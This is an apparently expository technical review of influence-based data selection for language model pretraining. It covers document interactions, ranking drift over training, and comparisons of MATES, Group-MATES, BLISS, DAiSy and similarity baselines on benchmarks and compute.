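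*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) reports that a small change in training settings, such as the learning rate, can reverse which of two datasets looks better in a small run, because each dataset has its own best settings. It proposes training the small models with a reduced learning rate, which makes their ranking of datasets agree better with that of large models tuned separately for each dataset.

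## How influence depends on other documents and on the stage of training

A probe score measures the effect of one document at one checkpoint. When a developer trains on the best-scoring documents, the model changes throughout training. A high-scoring document can therefore add little if the model has already trained on similar ones or has changed since the document was scored.

### Why single scores do not add up

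In the two-parameter example, document A has a probe score of 0.0375 at a learning rate of 0.05, if the reference loss has the same curvature as the training loss. If the corpus also holds an exact copy of A, and A's own loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter, a step on A halves both the copy's gradient and the reference gradient along that parameter. A step on the copy then lowers the reference loss by only 0.0094 more, so the two copies together lower it by 0.047 rather than 0.075, the sum of their separate scores. Document B acts on the other parameter, so it still lowers the loss by its full 0.025 after A, for a total of 0.0625. A developer who chose documents by their separate scores would pick the two copies of A, but A and B together lower the loss more.

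A Taylor expansion shows where the difference comes from. If the model takes a short gradient step on $x_1$ and then another on $x_2$, the joint score is

$$s(x_1, x_2) \approx s(x_1) + s(x_2) - \eta^2 \left[\, g_1^\top H_R\, g_2 + g_R^\top H_2\, g_1 \,\right]$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the documents' gradients at the checkpoint, $g_R$ is the reference gradient, $H_R$ is the Hessian of the reference loss and $H_2$ is the Hessian of the loss on $x_2$. The term with $H_R$ is positive when both steps go the same way along a direction that curves upward, so that less remains to gain by the time of the step on $x_2$. The term with $H_2$ reflects the change that training on $x_1$ makes to the gradient of $x_2$. (The steps in the example with A and B are long enough for higher-order terms to matter too.)

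For near-copies, both terms are usually positive and the joint score falls below the sum, which is called *cancellation*. The opposite, *amplification*, occurs when training on one document makes the other more useful. In their work on group effects, Yu, Peng and colleagues give an example with two texts. One is about finding whole-number solutions of $x - 4z = 44$, and it uses the fact that the greatest common divisor of 1 and 4 divides 44 to show that solutions exist. The other defines the greatest common divisor. Training on both lowered the reference loss by more than the sum of their individual scores.

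Yu, Peng and colleagues illustrate cancellation with two texts about education, one on what parents should teach their children and the other on the changing role of teachers. They attribute the cancellation to the texts' different perspectives, but the overlap in subject alone could produce the same result.

Interactions matter more in larger groups because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of documents. A group of 100 documents has 4,950 pairs, and a batch of 512 has 130,816. If the interaction in each pair cancels an average of 1 per cent of a single document's score, a group of 100 loses about half of its summed scores. In a random sample, cancellation and amplification might partly offset each other, but documents that a developer selects for the same task are more likely to have similar gradients, so cancellation should dominate. This may be why individual and group selection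 diverged after only about a hundred documents, well under the 256 or 512 in a single batch in that study.

Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples by summing the influences of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, expand the target loss to second order around the trained parameters, which adds a term for how well the effects of each pair of examples align. They compared both estimates with the results of retraining without the group, on six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. In all six, the estimate with the pairwise term followed the retraining results substantially better than the sum did.

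The same study also used the pairwise term to choose instruction-tuning data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, picking examples one at a time. The selected data did better than earlier methods based on influence or similarity on five of seven tasks. Ordinary influence-based selection did worse than random selection in this setting. Selecting examples by their individual scores can therefore fail even if each score is accurate, because the chosen examples repeat each other. But the retraining tests used much smaller models, and the Llama experiment was fine-tuning, so neither shows how large the interactions are in pretraining.

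### Learning interactions from pairs of documents

For their method, Group-MATES, Yu, Peng and colleagues measured interactions in pretraining directly. Starting from a checkpoint, they trained the model on one document and then on another, and recorded the drop in reference loss after both steps. They probed 80,000 pairs, with 128 examples from FLAN as the reference set. Most random pairs of web pages have little to do with each other, so in an additional round they chose partners that were especially similar or dissimilar.

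They then trained a *relational influence model* on the results. It turns each document into a vector $h$ and predicts the joint score as

$$\hat{s}(x_1, x_2) = w \cdot h_1 + \alpha \left( 1 - \frac{\cos(h_1, h_2)}{\beta} \right) w \cdot h_2$$

The products $w \cdot h_1$ and $w \cdot h_2$ are the predicted single scores, as in *MATES*. The cosine measures how similar the vectors are, from −1 to 1. Training adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. With those starting values, a copy of $x_1$ adds nothing to the joint score, an unrelated document adds its full score, and a document whose vector points the opposite way adds double its score. If two documents each have a predicted score of 0.0006 and their cosine is 0.8, the predicted joint score is 0.00072, compared with 0.0012 if the two scores were simply added.

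The formula discounts only the later document, so its prediction depends on the order of the documents. Suppose the two scores are 0.0006 and 0.0002, again with a cosine of 0.8. The joint prediction is 0.00064 with the better document first and 0.00032 with the worse one first. Swapping two short training steps should make much less difference than this. A formula that subtracted the same amount in either order would avoid the problem.

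The relational model predicted cancellation well but amplification poorly, especially in the most strongly amplifying pairs. Yu, Peng and colleagues leave the cause to future work. One possible cause is that the model uses a single cosine for both effects. Complementary texts usually share a subject, as the equation and the definition do, and text encoders tend to give such texts similar vectors. At the starting values, however, the formula predicts amplification only when the cosine is negative. Training can change the vectors, but it has to distinguish complementary pairs from redundant ones, even when both use much the same words.

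The relational model was trained on pairs, with no single-document scores among its labels, but it also predicted those scores better than a model trained on single documents. The additional round of probes raised the best correlation between predicted and measured joint scores by 0.2, and another round added little.

The pair experiments come from the study's first version, a preprint. In the version published at NeurIPS, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead sample stretches of training and record influence scores along the way. They still weight individual influences by the relationships among documents. Labels from longer stretches could capture effects that build up over many documents, which experiments on pairs cannot measure.

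### Choosing a group instead of a list

In their preprint, Yu, Peng and colleagues tested how much group selection could help by comparing four ways of choosing a fifth of the candidate documents for the last 100 steps of training, when the learning rate falls. The first was random, the second used an influence model for single documents, as *MATES* does, and the third used the relational model. The fourth was *greedy selection* with measured group effects, which repeatedly adds the document that most improves the result given those already chosen. They repeated the comparison on five splits of the data.

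Greedy selection nearly doubled the gain in benchmark performance. The relational model scored a relative 6 per cent higher than the single-document model. Its reference loss was also lower, but only after the first few steps. This delay is expected if cancellation is the main problem, because the documents chosen first have few others to repeat.

Greedy selection is a standard of comparison because it takes too much computation to be practical. Choosing 51,200 documents (100 batches of 512) from a pool five times as large would take about 12 billion probes if every remaining candidate needed a new probe after each choice. Greedy selection also may not find the best group. If two documents help only in combination, neither looks useful on its own, so it may never pick either. The true limit could therefore be higher than the near-doubling suggests.

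Group-MATES makes group selection affordable by predicting the interactions. It adds up a candidate's predicted pair scores with all the documents already chosen and picks the candidate with the best total. If the candidate is $x_1$ in each pair, this amounts to ranking candidates by

$$\hat{s}(x) - \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos(h_x, h_j)\, \hat{s}(x_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the documents already chosen. The penalty is an average over all of them, so a single exact copy among 1,000 otherwise unrelated documents lowers the candidate's rating by only a thousandth of the copy's score. The rule discourages taking too much of one kind of text, but it is a poor way to remove individual duplicates. This matters less on the corpus in the study, DCLM, because its developers had already removed duplicates.

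To save time, Group-MATES divides the documents into 10,000 clusters using the vectors from the relational model, then selects within each cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 10,000. Smaller groups also dilute the penalty for a near-copy less. Predicted cancellation was stronger within clusters than between them, where similarities were close to zero, so the method loses little information about redundancy. It may miss complementary pairs of documents in different clusters.

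A full training run without the relationship term kept about two thirds of the gain over random selection. Five symbolic tasks, such as checking brackets and copying patterns, accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the lost gain. The comparison used only one run of each version, so the benefit of modeling interactions is less certain here than in the repeated 100-step experiments.

### How rankings change during training

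Cancellation also acts over longer periods. After training on many stories, a model has less to learn from another story, even if thousands of steps separate that story from the earlier ones. What the model trains on after the probe can therefore lower a document's score.

Yu and colleagues compared probe scores from different checkpoints of their one-billion-parameter *MATES* model and found that different documents were most useful at different stages of training. They illustrate this with four of the 80,000 documents they ranked. The ranks in the table start from 0, as in their paper.

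| Document | High rank | Rank at another checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Blog story about Jonathan's illness | 0 at step 10,000 | 6,376 at step 20,000 |
| Wikipedia text about American football | 1 at step 20,000 | 22,998 at step 30,000 |
| Text on teaching critical thinking | 3 at step 30,000 | 452 at step 40,000 |
| Page about forklift training | 1 at step 40,000 | 5,954 at step 10,000 |

Four chosen examples can't establish the progression that Yu and colleagues see, from stories to facts, then to academic material, and finally to specialized topics. Some decline was also to be expected, because a document at the very top of one ranking has almost no room to rise in another.

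How far a high-ranking document falls depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both sets roughly follow a bell curve, the top document out of 80,000 would typically rank about 4th the next time at a correlation of 0.9, about 1,150th at 0.5 and about 7,600th at 0.3. The blog story's fall is typical of a correlation slightly above 0.3. The football text fell further than that, and the text on critical thinking fell much less. Yu and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate change, so the correlation over all documents was probably higher than the blog story and football text suggest.

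Noise in the probes is unlikely to explain the larger falls in rank. Yu and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint were not sensitive to whether the step used one document or a batch of 16, so noise alone probably would not move a document from first place to below 6,000th. Bias from the choice of 1,024 reference examples should also persist between checkpoints if the examples stay the same.

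Selection may speed up the change. From step 10,000, *MATES* trains on documents with high predicted scores. If stories score highly then, the model trains on more stories over the next 10,000 steps than it would under random selection, and further stories become less useful sooner. Probing the same documents in a run trained on randomly selected documents would show how much of the change comes from selection.

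The ranking was more stable in Xing and colleagues' code study, where scores at 80 and 100 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.69. That interval is a fifth of the run, the same share as 10,000 steps in *MATES*. However, it is the last fifth, when the model changes more slowly, and source code varies less than web text. The correlation therefore suggests that a sample's usefulness becomes fairly stable late in training, but not that a score from an early checkpoint would stay accurate for as long.

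### Which texts move a model toward its final state

A task loss can be awkward for comparing distant stages of training, because an early model may be learning things that the task will reward only later. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use the finished model as the target instead. They measure how much closer a training step brings the parameters to their final values, $\theta_T$. For a step that changes the parameters by $\Delta_t$, the contribution is

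$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_T - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t^\top (\theta_T - \theta_t) - \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is large when the step points toward the final parameters, and the second penalizes long steps. To divide the contribution among the documents in a batch, Nishida and colleagues treat training as plain gradient descent, so that each document supplies its own part $\Delta_{t,k}$ of the step. The document's share is

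$$2\,\Delta_{t,k}^\top (\theta_T - \theta_t) - \Delta_{t,k}^\top \Delta_t$$

The last term makes a document's share depend on the rest of its batch. A document that moves the parameters in the same direction as the others has more deducted from its share, much as a near-copy loses value in the formula for pairs.

Nishida and colleagues applied this measure to 18 training runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including repeated runs with different initial parameters or data orders. Each run has 154 public checkpoints and covers 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The method needs no retraining, but it has to treat every document used between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on it at the earlier one.

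For each interval between checkpoints, they then drew 100 documents from each of 26 subject areas and examined which kinds of text were among the top and bottom 5 per cent of contributors. In the first half of training, science and computing made up much of the bottom group. Later, science and computing made up less of that group and books and literature made up more, while science and technology became more common in the top group. This reversal appeared broadly across the 18 runs, so it does not depend on one model size or random seed.

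The other detailed results come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. For this model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. In the middle of training, the hardest-to-predict fifth of documents accounted for about 25 per cent of the total normalized contribution, and the easiest fifth for about 15 per cent. Both shares were close to 20 per cent at the beginning and end of training.

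Until about step 70,000, barely more than 1 per cent of documents pushed this model away from its final parameters. The share then rose to 8–10 per cent near the end, still far below the roughly 50 per cent expected if the documents' gradients had no relation to the remaining path. As that path gets shorter, its direction depends more on the particular documents still to come, so more gradients will oppose it by chance. The rise therefore doesn't mean that a tenth of the late training data was harmful.

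Most importantly, a document's effect on the distance to the final parameters can differ from its effect on task loss. A document could teach the model something useful for a task through a change that later training reverses, which would give it a positive probe score but a negative contribution under the distance measure. Another document could move the model toward its final parameters in a direction that has no effect on the task. The final parameters also depend on the random seed, so they are only one of many possible outcomes.

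The approximation is least accurate early in training, which is the period the claim about literature covers. In the smallest model, the correlation between approximate and exact contributions rose from 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 to 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 11,000 and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. Random errors would obscure differences between subjects rather than create them, so the reversal is probably real within this measure. But even the "exact" contributions assume plain gradient descent, while language models normally train with an optimizer such as Adam, which would rescale the documents' contributions.

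Research on task loss has produced similar results. According to Nishida and colleagues, an earlier study led by Jiachen Wang used mathematical text as the reference and found that scientific papers from ArXiv and code from GitHub had unusually high value. General web text contributed more early in training and less later. The value in that study is closer to what a probe measures because it depends on a loss rather than on distance. The change over training also fits the order that Yu and colleagues saw in *MATES*, where general material came before specialized material.

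Nishida and colleagues suggest that developers could vary the mix of data by stage. Their measurements don't show whether this would help, because they come from a run in which the documents arrived in a mixed order, and they treat that run's final parameters as fixed. Moving the scientific texts to the end would change both the course of training and the final parameters, so only a training run with the new order could show whether the result was better.

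Lee and colleagues' results on arithmetic models suggest that influence can also change suddenly. The effect of removing data was hardest to predict just as those models began to solve the problems. If a new ability appears within a few hundred steps, probes just before and just after it may rank documents quite differently.

### How long a probe score stays valid

Yu and colleagues tested how often to update the scores in *MATES*. They trained the 410-million-parameter model from step 40,000 to step 50,000, refreshing the influence model every 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the nine tasks with zero and two worked examples in the prompt.

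| Steps between refreshes | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| 2,500 | 45.6% | 46.0% |

More frequent refreshes brought no visible benefit. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model's preferences may not change much within 5,000 steps. The test is consistent with that, but it could easily have missed a moderate change. Suppose the correlation between old and current scores falls to 0.69 over 10,000 steps, as it did over the same share of the code run, and the fall is steady. Scores refreshed every 10,000 steps would then have an average correlation of 0.84 with the current ones, compared with 0.96 for scores refreshed every 2,500 steps. By the bell-curve estimate, the more frequent refreshes would capture about 14 per cent more of the possible gain. The smaller *MATES* model gained 1.3 points over random selection in its whole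 run, so the difference would be at most 0.2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.6 for a difference between two of these averages.

The possible improvement from refreshing more often is therefore small at this stage of training. But with 20,000 probes per refresh, refreshing every 2,500 steps takes four times as many probes as refreshing every 10,000. Scoring the pool takes about the same work either way, because each round has to supply documents for fewer steps when refreshes are more frequent.

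Earlier in training, 10,000 steps may be too long to wait between refreshes. The refresh test covered only the last fifth of the run, and the largest changes in rank among the four examples came before step 30,000. When Yu and colleagues selected data with influence models that they never refreshed, benchmark accuracy was notably lower, especially in the early stages. This shows that scores go out of date over a whole run, but it doesn't show whether refreshing every 2,500 steps early in training would work better than refreshing every 10,000.

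The influence model's predictions also become less accurate as they age. If they have a correlation of 0.7 with current probe scores, and those scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the scores 10,000 steps later, the predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the later scores, assuming the model's errors are unrelated to the changes in the scores. Selection would then achieve less than half of the possible gain by the end of the interval.

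A developer can measure how much influence scores change as training continues by probing the same documents again at a later checkpoint. With 2,000 documents, the correlation between the old and new scores has a standard error of about 0.02. Yu and colleagues report 2.5 seconds per probe for the larger model, so computing the new scores would take less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

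## Pretraining runs on documents chosen by influence

Document scores overlap and go out of date, but they may still be good enough for choosing data. Researchers test this by comparing the benchmark scores of a model trained on documents chosen by influence and a model trained on random documents. In most comparisons the first model scores higher, typically by one to five percentage points. The margin depends on the document pool, the reference task and the share of the pool that the method rejects.

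### MATES on C4

Yu and colleagues trained each of their models on 25 billion tokens of C4. They compared *MATES* with random selection, with LESS and DsDm, and with three methods that don't estimate influence. DSIR picks pages whose word patterns resemble Wikipedia's, SemDeDup removes pages that nearly duplicate others in meaning, and QuRating picks pages that a language model rates as educational. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, with total operations (in units of $10^{19}$) in parentheses.

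| Selection method | 410M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 (6.35) | 46.4 (17.67) |
| DSIR | 44.3 (6.35) | 46.3 (17.67) |
| LESS | 44.6 (246.35) | not run |
| DsDm | 44.9 (10.72) | 46.7 (22.04) |
| QuRating | 45.2 (26.35) | 46.9 (37.67) |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 (7.81) | 47.1 (19.13) |
| MATES | 45.8 (8.11) | 47.5 (19.97) |

*MATES* gained 1.3 points over random selection at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. Some of this could be luck in which questions the tests happen to contain. For the smaller model trained on random documents, the standard errors of the nine tasks give the average an error of

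$$\frac{1}{9}\sqrt{1.5^2+1.0^2+1.3^2+1.7^2+2.0^2+0.9^2+0.5^2+1.1^2+1.4^2} \approx 0.45$$

points. As in the short final-stage comparison with DsDm, the difference between two such averages then has a standard error of about 0.64, or somewhat less because the models answered the same questions. The gains are therefore at least 2.0 and 1.7 standard errors.

The results on individual tasks strengthen the case. *MATES* beat random selection on eight of nine tasks at the smaller size and on all nine at the larger, which chance in the choice of test questions would rarely produce on its own. A lucky training run could also produce this pattern, because a favorable seed can raise accuracy on many tasks at once. The standard errors leave out this variation between runs, and the main comparison has only one run per method and size. Hao and colleagues later trained two models with 2.8 billion parameters,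 and although the first round used random data for both, the models averaged 45.9 and 45.2 per cent. That gap is more than half the size of the *MATES* gain, which hints at how large the variation between runs may be.

Yu and colleagues also varied the share of documents that *MATES* keeps, from one in 200 to one in two. It beat random selection at every share they tried, though by less at the extremes. A lucky seed is less likely to explain gains in several runs than a gain in one. But if all the runs were compared with the same random baseline, an unlucky seed in that baseline would inflate every gain.

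SemDeDup is a stronger baseline than random selection. It gained 0.7 points at both sizes, over half of what *MATES* gained, with fewer operations and no reference task. *MATES* led it by 0.6 and 0.4 points, both within one standard error. Removing near-duplicates may therefore achieve much of what influence selection does on C4.

For the larger model, Yu and colleagues report that *MATES* matched the final result of random selection with 43.3 per cent of the operations. This figure is imprecise because accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a small error in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in compute. From that point to the end of its run, *MATES* gained 1.1 points while its total operations grew by a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 0.8 points per doubling. If accuracy rose steadily at that rate, one standard error of 0.64 points would be equivalent to a factor of about 1.7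 in compute, giving a range from about 25 to 75 per cent.

### A pool that developers had already filtered

The group-selection study used the DCLM corpus, which is a harder test because its developers had already removed duplicates and filtered the text with a quality classifier. Yu, Peng and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter model on 32.8 billion tokens and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.0 billion tokens. Their core score is the average over 22 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

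| Selection method | 412M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| Quad | 0.224 | 0.293 |
| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |

Quad estimates influence for clusters of documents rather than single documents. The educational-quality classifier scored slightly below random selection overall at the larger size. It scored highest on world knowledge but only 0.147 on reading comprehension, compared with 0.221 for random selection. Filtering for educational value a second time apparently removed text that the model needed for other abilities.

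*MATES* improved on random selection by 0.009 at the smaller size and 0.008 at the larger. The gains on C4 therefore probably don't come only from avoiding duplicates and poor pages. But the study has one run per method and no standard errors, so differences this small are uncertain.

Group-MATES improved the core score by 10.1 per cent for the smaller model but only 4.2 per cent for the larger. Part of the decline is due to the larger model's higher random baseline, which means the same absolute gain of 0.022 would have been an improvement of only 7.3 per cent. The absolute gain also fell, to 0.012, and five symbolic tasks account for about three quarters of that fall. On the other 17 tasks, the larger model benefited nearly as much as the smaller one.

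The two runs differ in training length as well as model size, so they do not establish that influence selection stops working in large models. The smaller model trained on about 80 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 20. Perhaps the smaller model had already learned most of what random text could teach it and so gained more from careful selection. Separating the effects of size and training length would require training the larger model at 80 tokens per parameter too, or about 110 billion tokens.

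### Scores that look further ahead

Hao and colleagues compared *BLISS* with *MATES* on C4. *BLISS* scores documents by their effect on a small proxy model over several steps. The tokens column gives the length of each run.

| Model | Tokens | Random | MATES | BLISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 25 billion | 44.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Pythia, 1B | 25 billion | 46.4 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 15 billion | not run | 47.6 | 49.0 |

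The leads over *MATES* at the two smaller sizes are well within the sampling error. HellaSwag gives clearer evidence because it has by far the smallest standard error of the nine tasks. The one-billion-parameter *BLISS* model scored 47.8 per cent on it, compared with 45.3 for *MATES* and 43.8 for random selection. The gap to *MATES* is about three and a half standard errors. But *BLISS* scored 2.9 points lower than *MATES* on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

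For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, Hao and colleagues reused the documents that each method had chosen for the one-billion-parameter model. *BLISS* was 0.7 points behind the other method after the initial round of random data but finished 1.4 points ahead. This supports choosing data once with smaller models and reusing it for a larger one. However, no run used random data throughout, so it's unclear how much either method improved the larger model.

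In the code study by Xing and colleagues, probed scores identified useful samples, but training on 100 billion tokens selected by predicted scores did no better than training on randomly selected data. Nobody has yet tried a long run on code selected with accurate scores.

### Where embedding similarity comes close

An influence score requires the model's gradients or a training step. A simpler method uses a text encoder to turn each document into a vector, then picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the average vector of the reference examples. This choice doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Fan and Jaggi compared this method with *DAiSy*, their gradient-based selector, in runs of 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb.

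They built their reference set from the training questions of five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, SciQ and HellaSwag. They tested the models on held-out questions from these five and on three other benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on all eight, with GPU-hours in parentheses. The GPU-hours exclude the time spent encoding the corpus, which both *DAiSy* and the similarity method require.

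| Selection method | Share of candidates kept | 124M model | 720M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | all | 43.22 (28.8) | 49.01 (116.6) |
| MATES | 1 in 5 | 43.61 (66.5 to 76.8) | not run |
| Similarity | 1 in 4 | 45.11 (32.8) | 51.63 (120.2) |
| DAiSy | 1 in 4 | 45.15 (33.7) | 52.40 (123.5) |
| Similarity | 1 in 16 | 45.61 (35.5) | 52.44 (121.9) |
| DAiSy | 1 in 16 | 46.93 (34.4) | 53.77 (129.2) |
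| Similarity | 1 in 64 | 46.38 (43.5) | 51.84 (126.6) |
| DAiSy | 1 in 64 | 48.52 (43.4) | 54.11 (130.8) |

Fan and Jaggi trained each model once, but their control runs give a rough estimate of the noise. When the reference set was ordinary web pages from 16 topics, *DAiSy* chose nearly the same mix of topics as random sampling. Three small models trained this way averaged 43.55, 42.73 and 43.08. The standard deviation of these three results and the random baseline is 0.34, so a difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.5.

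By that measure, the small model's accuracy with *MATES* is indistinguishable from its accuracy with random selection, but *MATES* lowered the loss on the target tasks by 0.086, more than the control runs differed from random selection. *DAiSy* and the similarity method are indistinguishable from each other when each keeps one candidate in four. *DAiSy* has a clear lead of 1.3 points when each keeps one in 16, and 2.1 points at one in 64.

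The similarity method achieved 82 to 92 per cent of *DAiSy*'s reduction in target loss across both model sizes and all three settings in the table. Most of the improvement in loss therefore came from picking text that resembles the benchmarks, which doesn't require measuring influence. The similarity method's share of *DAiSy*'s accuracy gain varied more, from 55 to 98 per cent.

Similarity did worse when the target was broader. Fan and Jaggi also tried a reference set without benchmark questions, made up of 721 highly rated documents from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. At one in 64, the larger model averaged 53.05 with *DAiSy* and 50.57 with similarity. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave 52.15, so *DAiSy* did slightly better than an ordinary quality filter and similarity did worse. At one in four, *DAiSy* did slightly worse than training on FineWeb-Edu at both model sizes.

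In a pool of six languages, with high-quality web pages as the reference set, selecting documents by similarity raised the loss on the target tasks from 3.53 to 3.61, while *DAiSy* lowered it to 3.24. Selection by the encoder's similarity scores had removed almost all the Chinese text, which made up half of the pool. Gradients from the model in training evidently contain information that a fixed encoder's vectors lack.

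Most of the English gains remained after instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to respond to requests. The strictest *DAiSy* model with the FineWeb-Edu reference then scored 51.2 per cent on seven reasoning tasks in chat format, compared with 46.6 for random selection and 50.4 for training on FineWeb-Edu. With plain prompts, however, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 0.3 points higher than the *DAiSy* model.

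### Whether the gains cover the cost of selection

The best-known objection comes from *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023), which tested methods meant to speed up language model training, including some that choose which examples to train on. The gains vanished when the methods were compared with ordinary training that had the same compute budget and a fully decayed learning rate. A selection method therefore has to work better than using the same compute for more ordinary training.

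At one billion parameters, *MATES* seems to gain more than random selection would from the same extra compute. Selection added about 32 per cent to the training time. If random selection improves by about 0.8 points per doubling of compute, 32 per cent more training would add 0.3 points, compared with the observed gain of 1.1. For the 124-million-parameter model, *MATES* more than doubled the GPU-hours for a gain of 0.4 points, while random selection improving at the same rate would have gained more than 0.8.

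Fan and Jaggi compared the methods after 28.8 GPU-hours. Random selection had finished training with a target loss of 3.52, while *MATES* was at 3.57 and *OPUS* at 3.63. But *MATES* had used 17.9 of those hours for selection and was only about 38 per cent of the way through its training. If it followed the same schedule as the other runs, its learning rate was still at about 70 per cent of its peak, and loss usually falls as the rate decays. *OPUS* was even earlier in its training. Kaddour and colleagues' point about decayed learning rates applies here in reverse, because only the baseline had finished when it was compared with the selection methods. It would be fairer to plan each run to end after 28.8 GPU-hours.

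*OPUS* looks much better in its own study, where it beat random selection in all four comparisons that used GPT-2 models. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has eight billion parameters, on scientific text. Half a billion selected tokens gave better results than three billion unselected ones. This model is larger than any in the other runs, but it had already completed its general pretraining, and selecting data from a specialized corpus is easier than selecting it from the open web.

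*DAiSy* shows the clearest net compute saving, at least on the tasks it targets. It kept one candidate document in four and reached the final target loss of random selection with 7.6 times fewer tokens for the small model and 4.7 times fewer for the larger one. With an allowance for encoding the candidate documents, the small model would have needed roughly 7 GPU-hours to reach that loss instead of 28.8. The similarity method achieves most of the same saving, so this result doesn't establish that influence was the reason.

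### Narrow targets

Scoring documents by their influence on one task may favor those that help with that task and little else. *MATES* used LAMBADA as its reference task and improved accuracy on nine other tests, which partly answers this concern. In Fan and Jaggi's runs, *MATES* also left the loss on ordinary FineWeb text unchanged.

Stricter selection for benchmark questions made the models worse at things they weren't selected for. The 720-million-parameter model trained on one candidate in 64 had a loss of 2.99 on ordinary web text, compared with 2.59 for random selection. Even the 124-million-parameter model trained on random pages did better, with a loss of 2.89. The larger model's accuracy on LAMBADA, which was not a target here, fell from 42.9 to 37.6 per cent. On the eight-task average, though, the smaller model with the same strict selection came within half a point of the larger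 model trained on random pages.

In a more extreme case from the multilingual runs, *DAiSy* at one in 16 drew about 80 per cent of its text from Chinese, even though its reference set of benchmark questions was balanced across six languages. Loss fell in Chinese and rose in the other five languages. Using high-quality web pages as the reference set instead gave a more even mix, with Chinese at 25 to 30 per cent, and a lower loss on the target tasks.

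Xing and colleagues warn of the same danger for code, where a narrow validation set could lead a model to learn the patterns of a benchmark instead of general programming. Developers can reduce the risk with a broader reference set and less strict selection, but the gains on the target tasks will be smaller. Accuracy on those tasks does not measure the damage, so a fair evaluation also needs to include the loss on ordinary text and some unrelated benchmarks.

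### When the data runs out

Most of these experiments assume a pool much larger than the training run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri et al., 2026) argues that filtering may lose its value when a model has to repeat its data. If a developer has 100 billion tokens and enough compute to train on all of them once, selecting a fifth of them means training on that fifth five times. The model learns less from the repeats than from the first pass, and it might have learned something new from the rejected documents.

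Fan and Jaggi tested this situation with a pool of 10 billion tokens, which random sampling repeated about 3.4 times with no visible harm. At its default settings, *DAiSy* kept selecting the same documents and overfitted after about 20 billion tokens. So did the similarity method, which never recovered. A version of *DAiSy* that forgot old labels faster avoided the problem and finished with a target loss of 3.33. This still beat random selection, but by only a little over half as much as *DAiSy* did with the full pool at the same strictness.

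This version used 43 per cent of the documents, so it repeated each one about eight times on average. Penalizing documents that push the model in the same direction as recent training improved the results further. Selection still helped in this experiment, though by less. With many more passes over the pool, using all the documents could still become the better choice.

### Documents as the unit of selection

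A page may contain both useful and harmful text, and a single score for the whole page averages the two. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *IF-Guide*, which uses influence functions to make language models less toxic. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Scoring individual tokens and discouraging the model from learning the harmful ones worked better.

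Coalson and colleagues' result concerns unwanted behavior rather than benchmark accuracy, and the two can respond differently to data selection. A model may need only a few examples to learn an insult, so the remaining 90 per cent of the corpus can still teach it. Useful knowledge often builds up over many pages, so changing the overall mix is more effective. Their finding suggests that selecting pretraining data by token scores might work better than selecting it by document scores, but none of the runs above tested this.

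An attribution method's success at one use of influence is also weak evidence that it will succeed at another. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, compares them on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing factual statements to their sources. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. Developers who want better pretraining data should therefore judge a method by the models trained on the data it selects, not by how well it finds the source of a fact.

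Matlin and colleagues propose testing selection by attribution against the alternatives on the same total budget. For the methods in this section, that budget would have to include probing, encoding the corpus and scoring rejected candidates. The alternatives should include deduplication and embedding similarity as well as longer training on random documents, since both performed nearly as well as influence selection in some of these runs.

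Such a test also needs repeated runs. If results vary between seeds by about 0.34 points, as in Fan and Jaggi's control runs, two pairs of runs would usually be enough to detect a one-point gain over random selection. Detecting a 0.4-point lead, such as that of *BLISS* over *MATES* at one billion parameters, would take about a dozen pairs.
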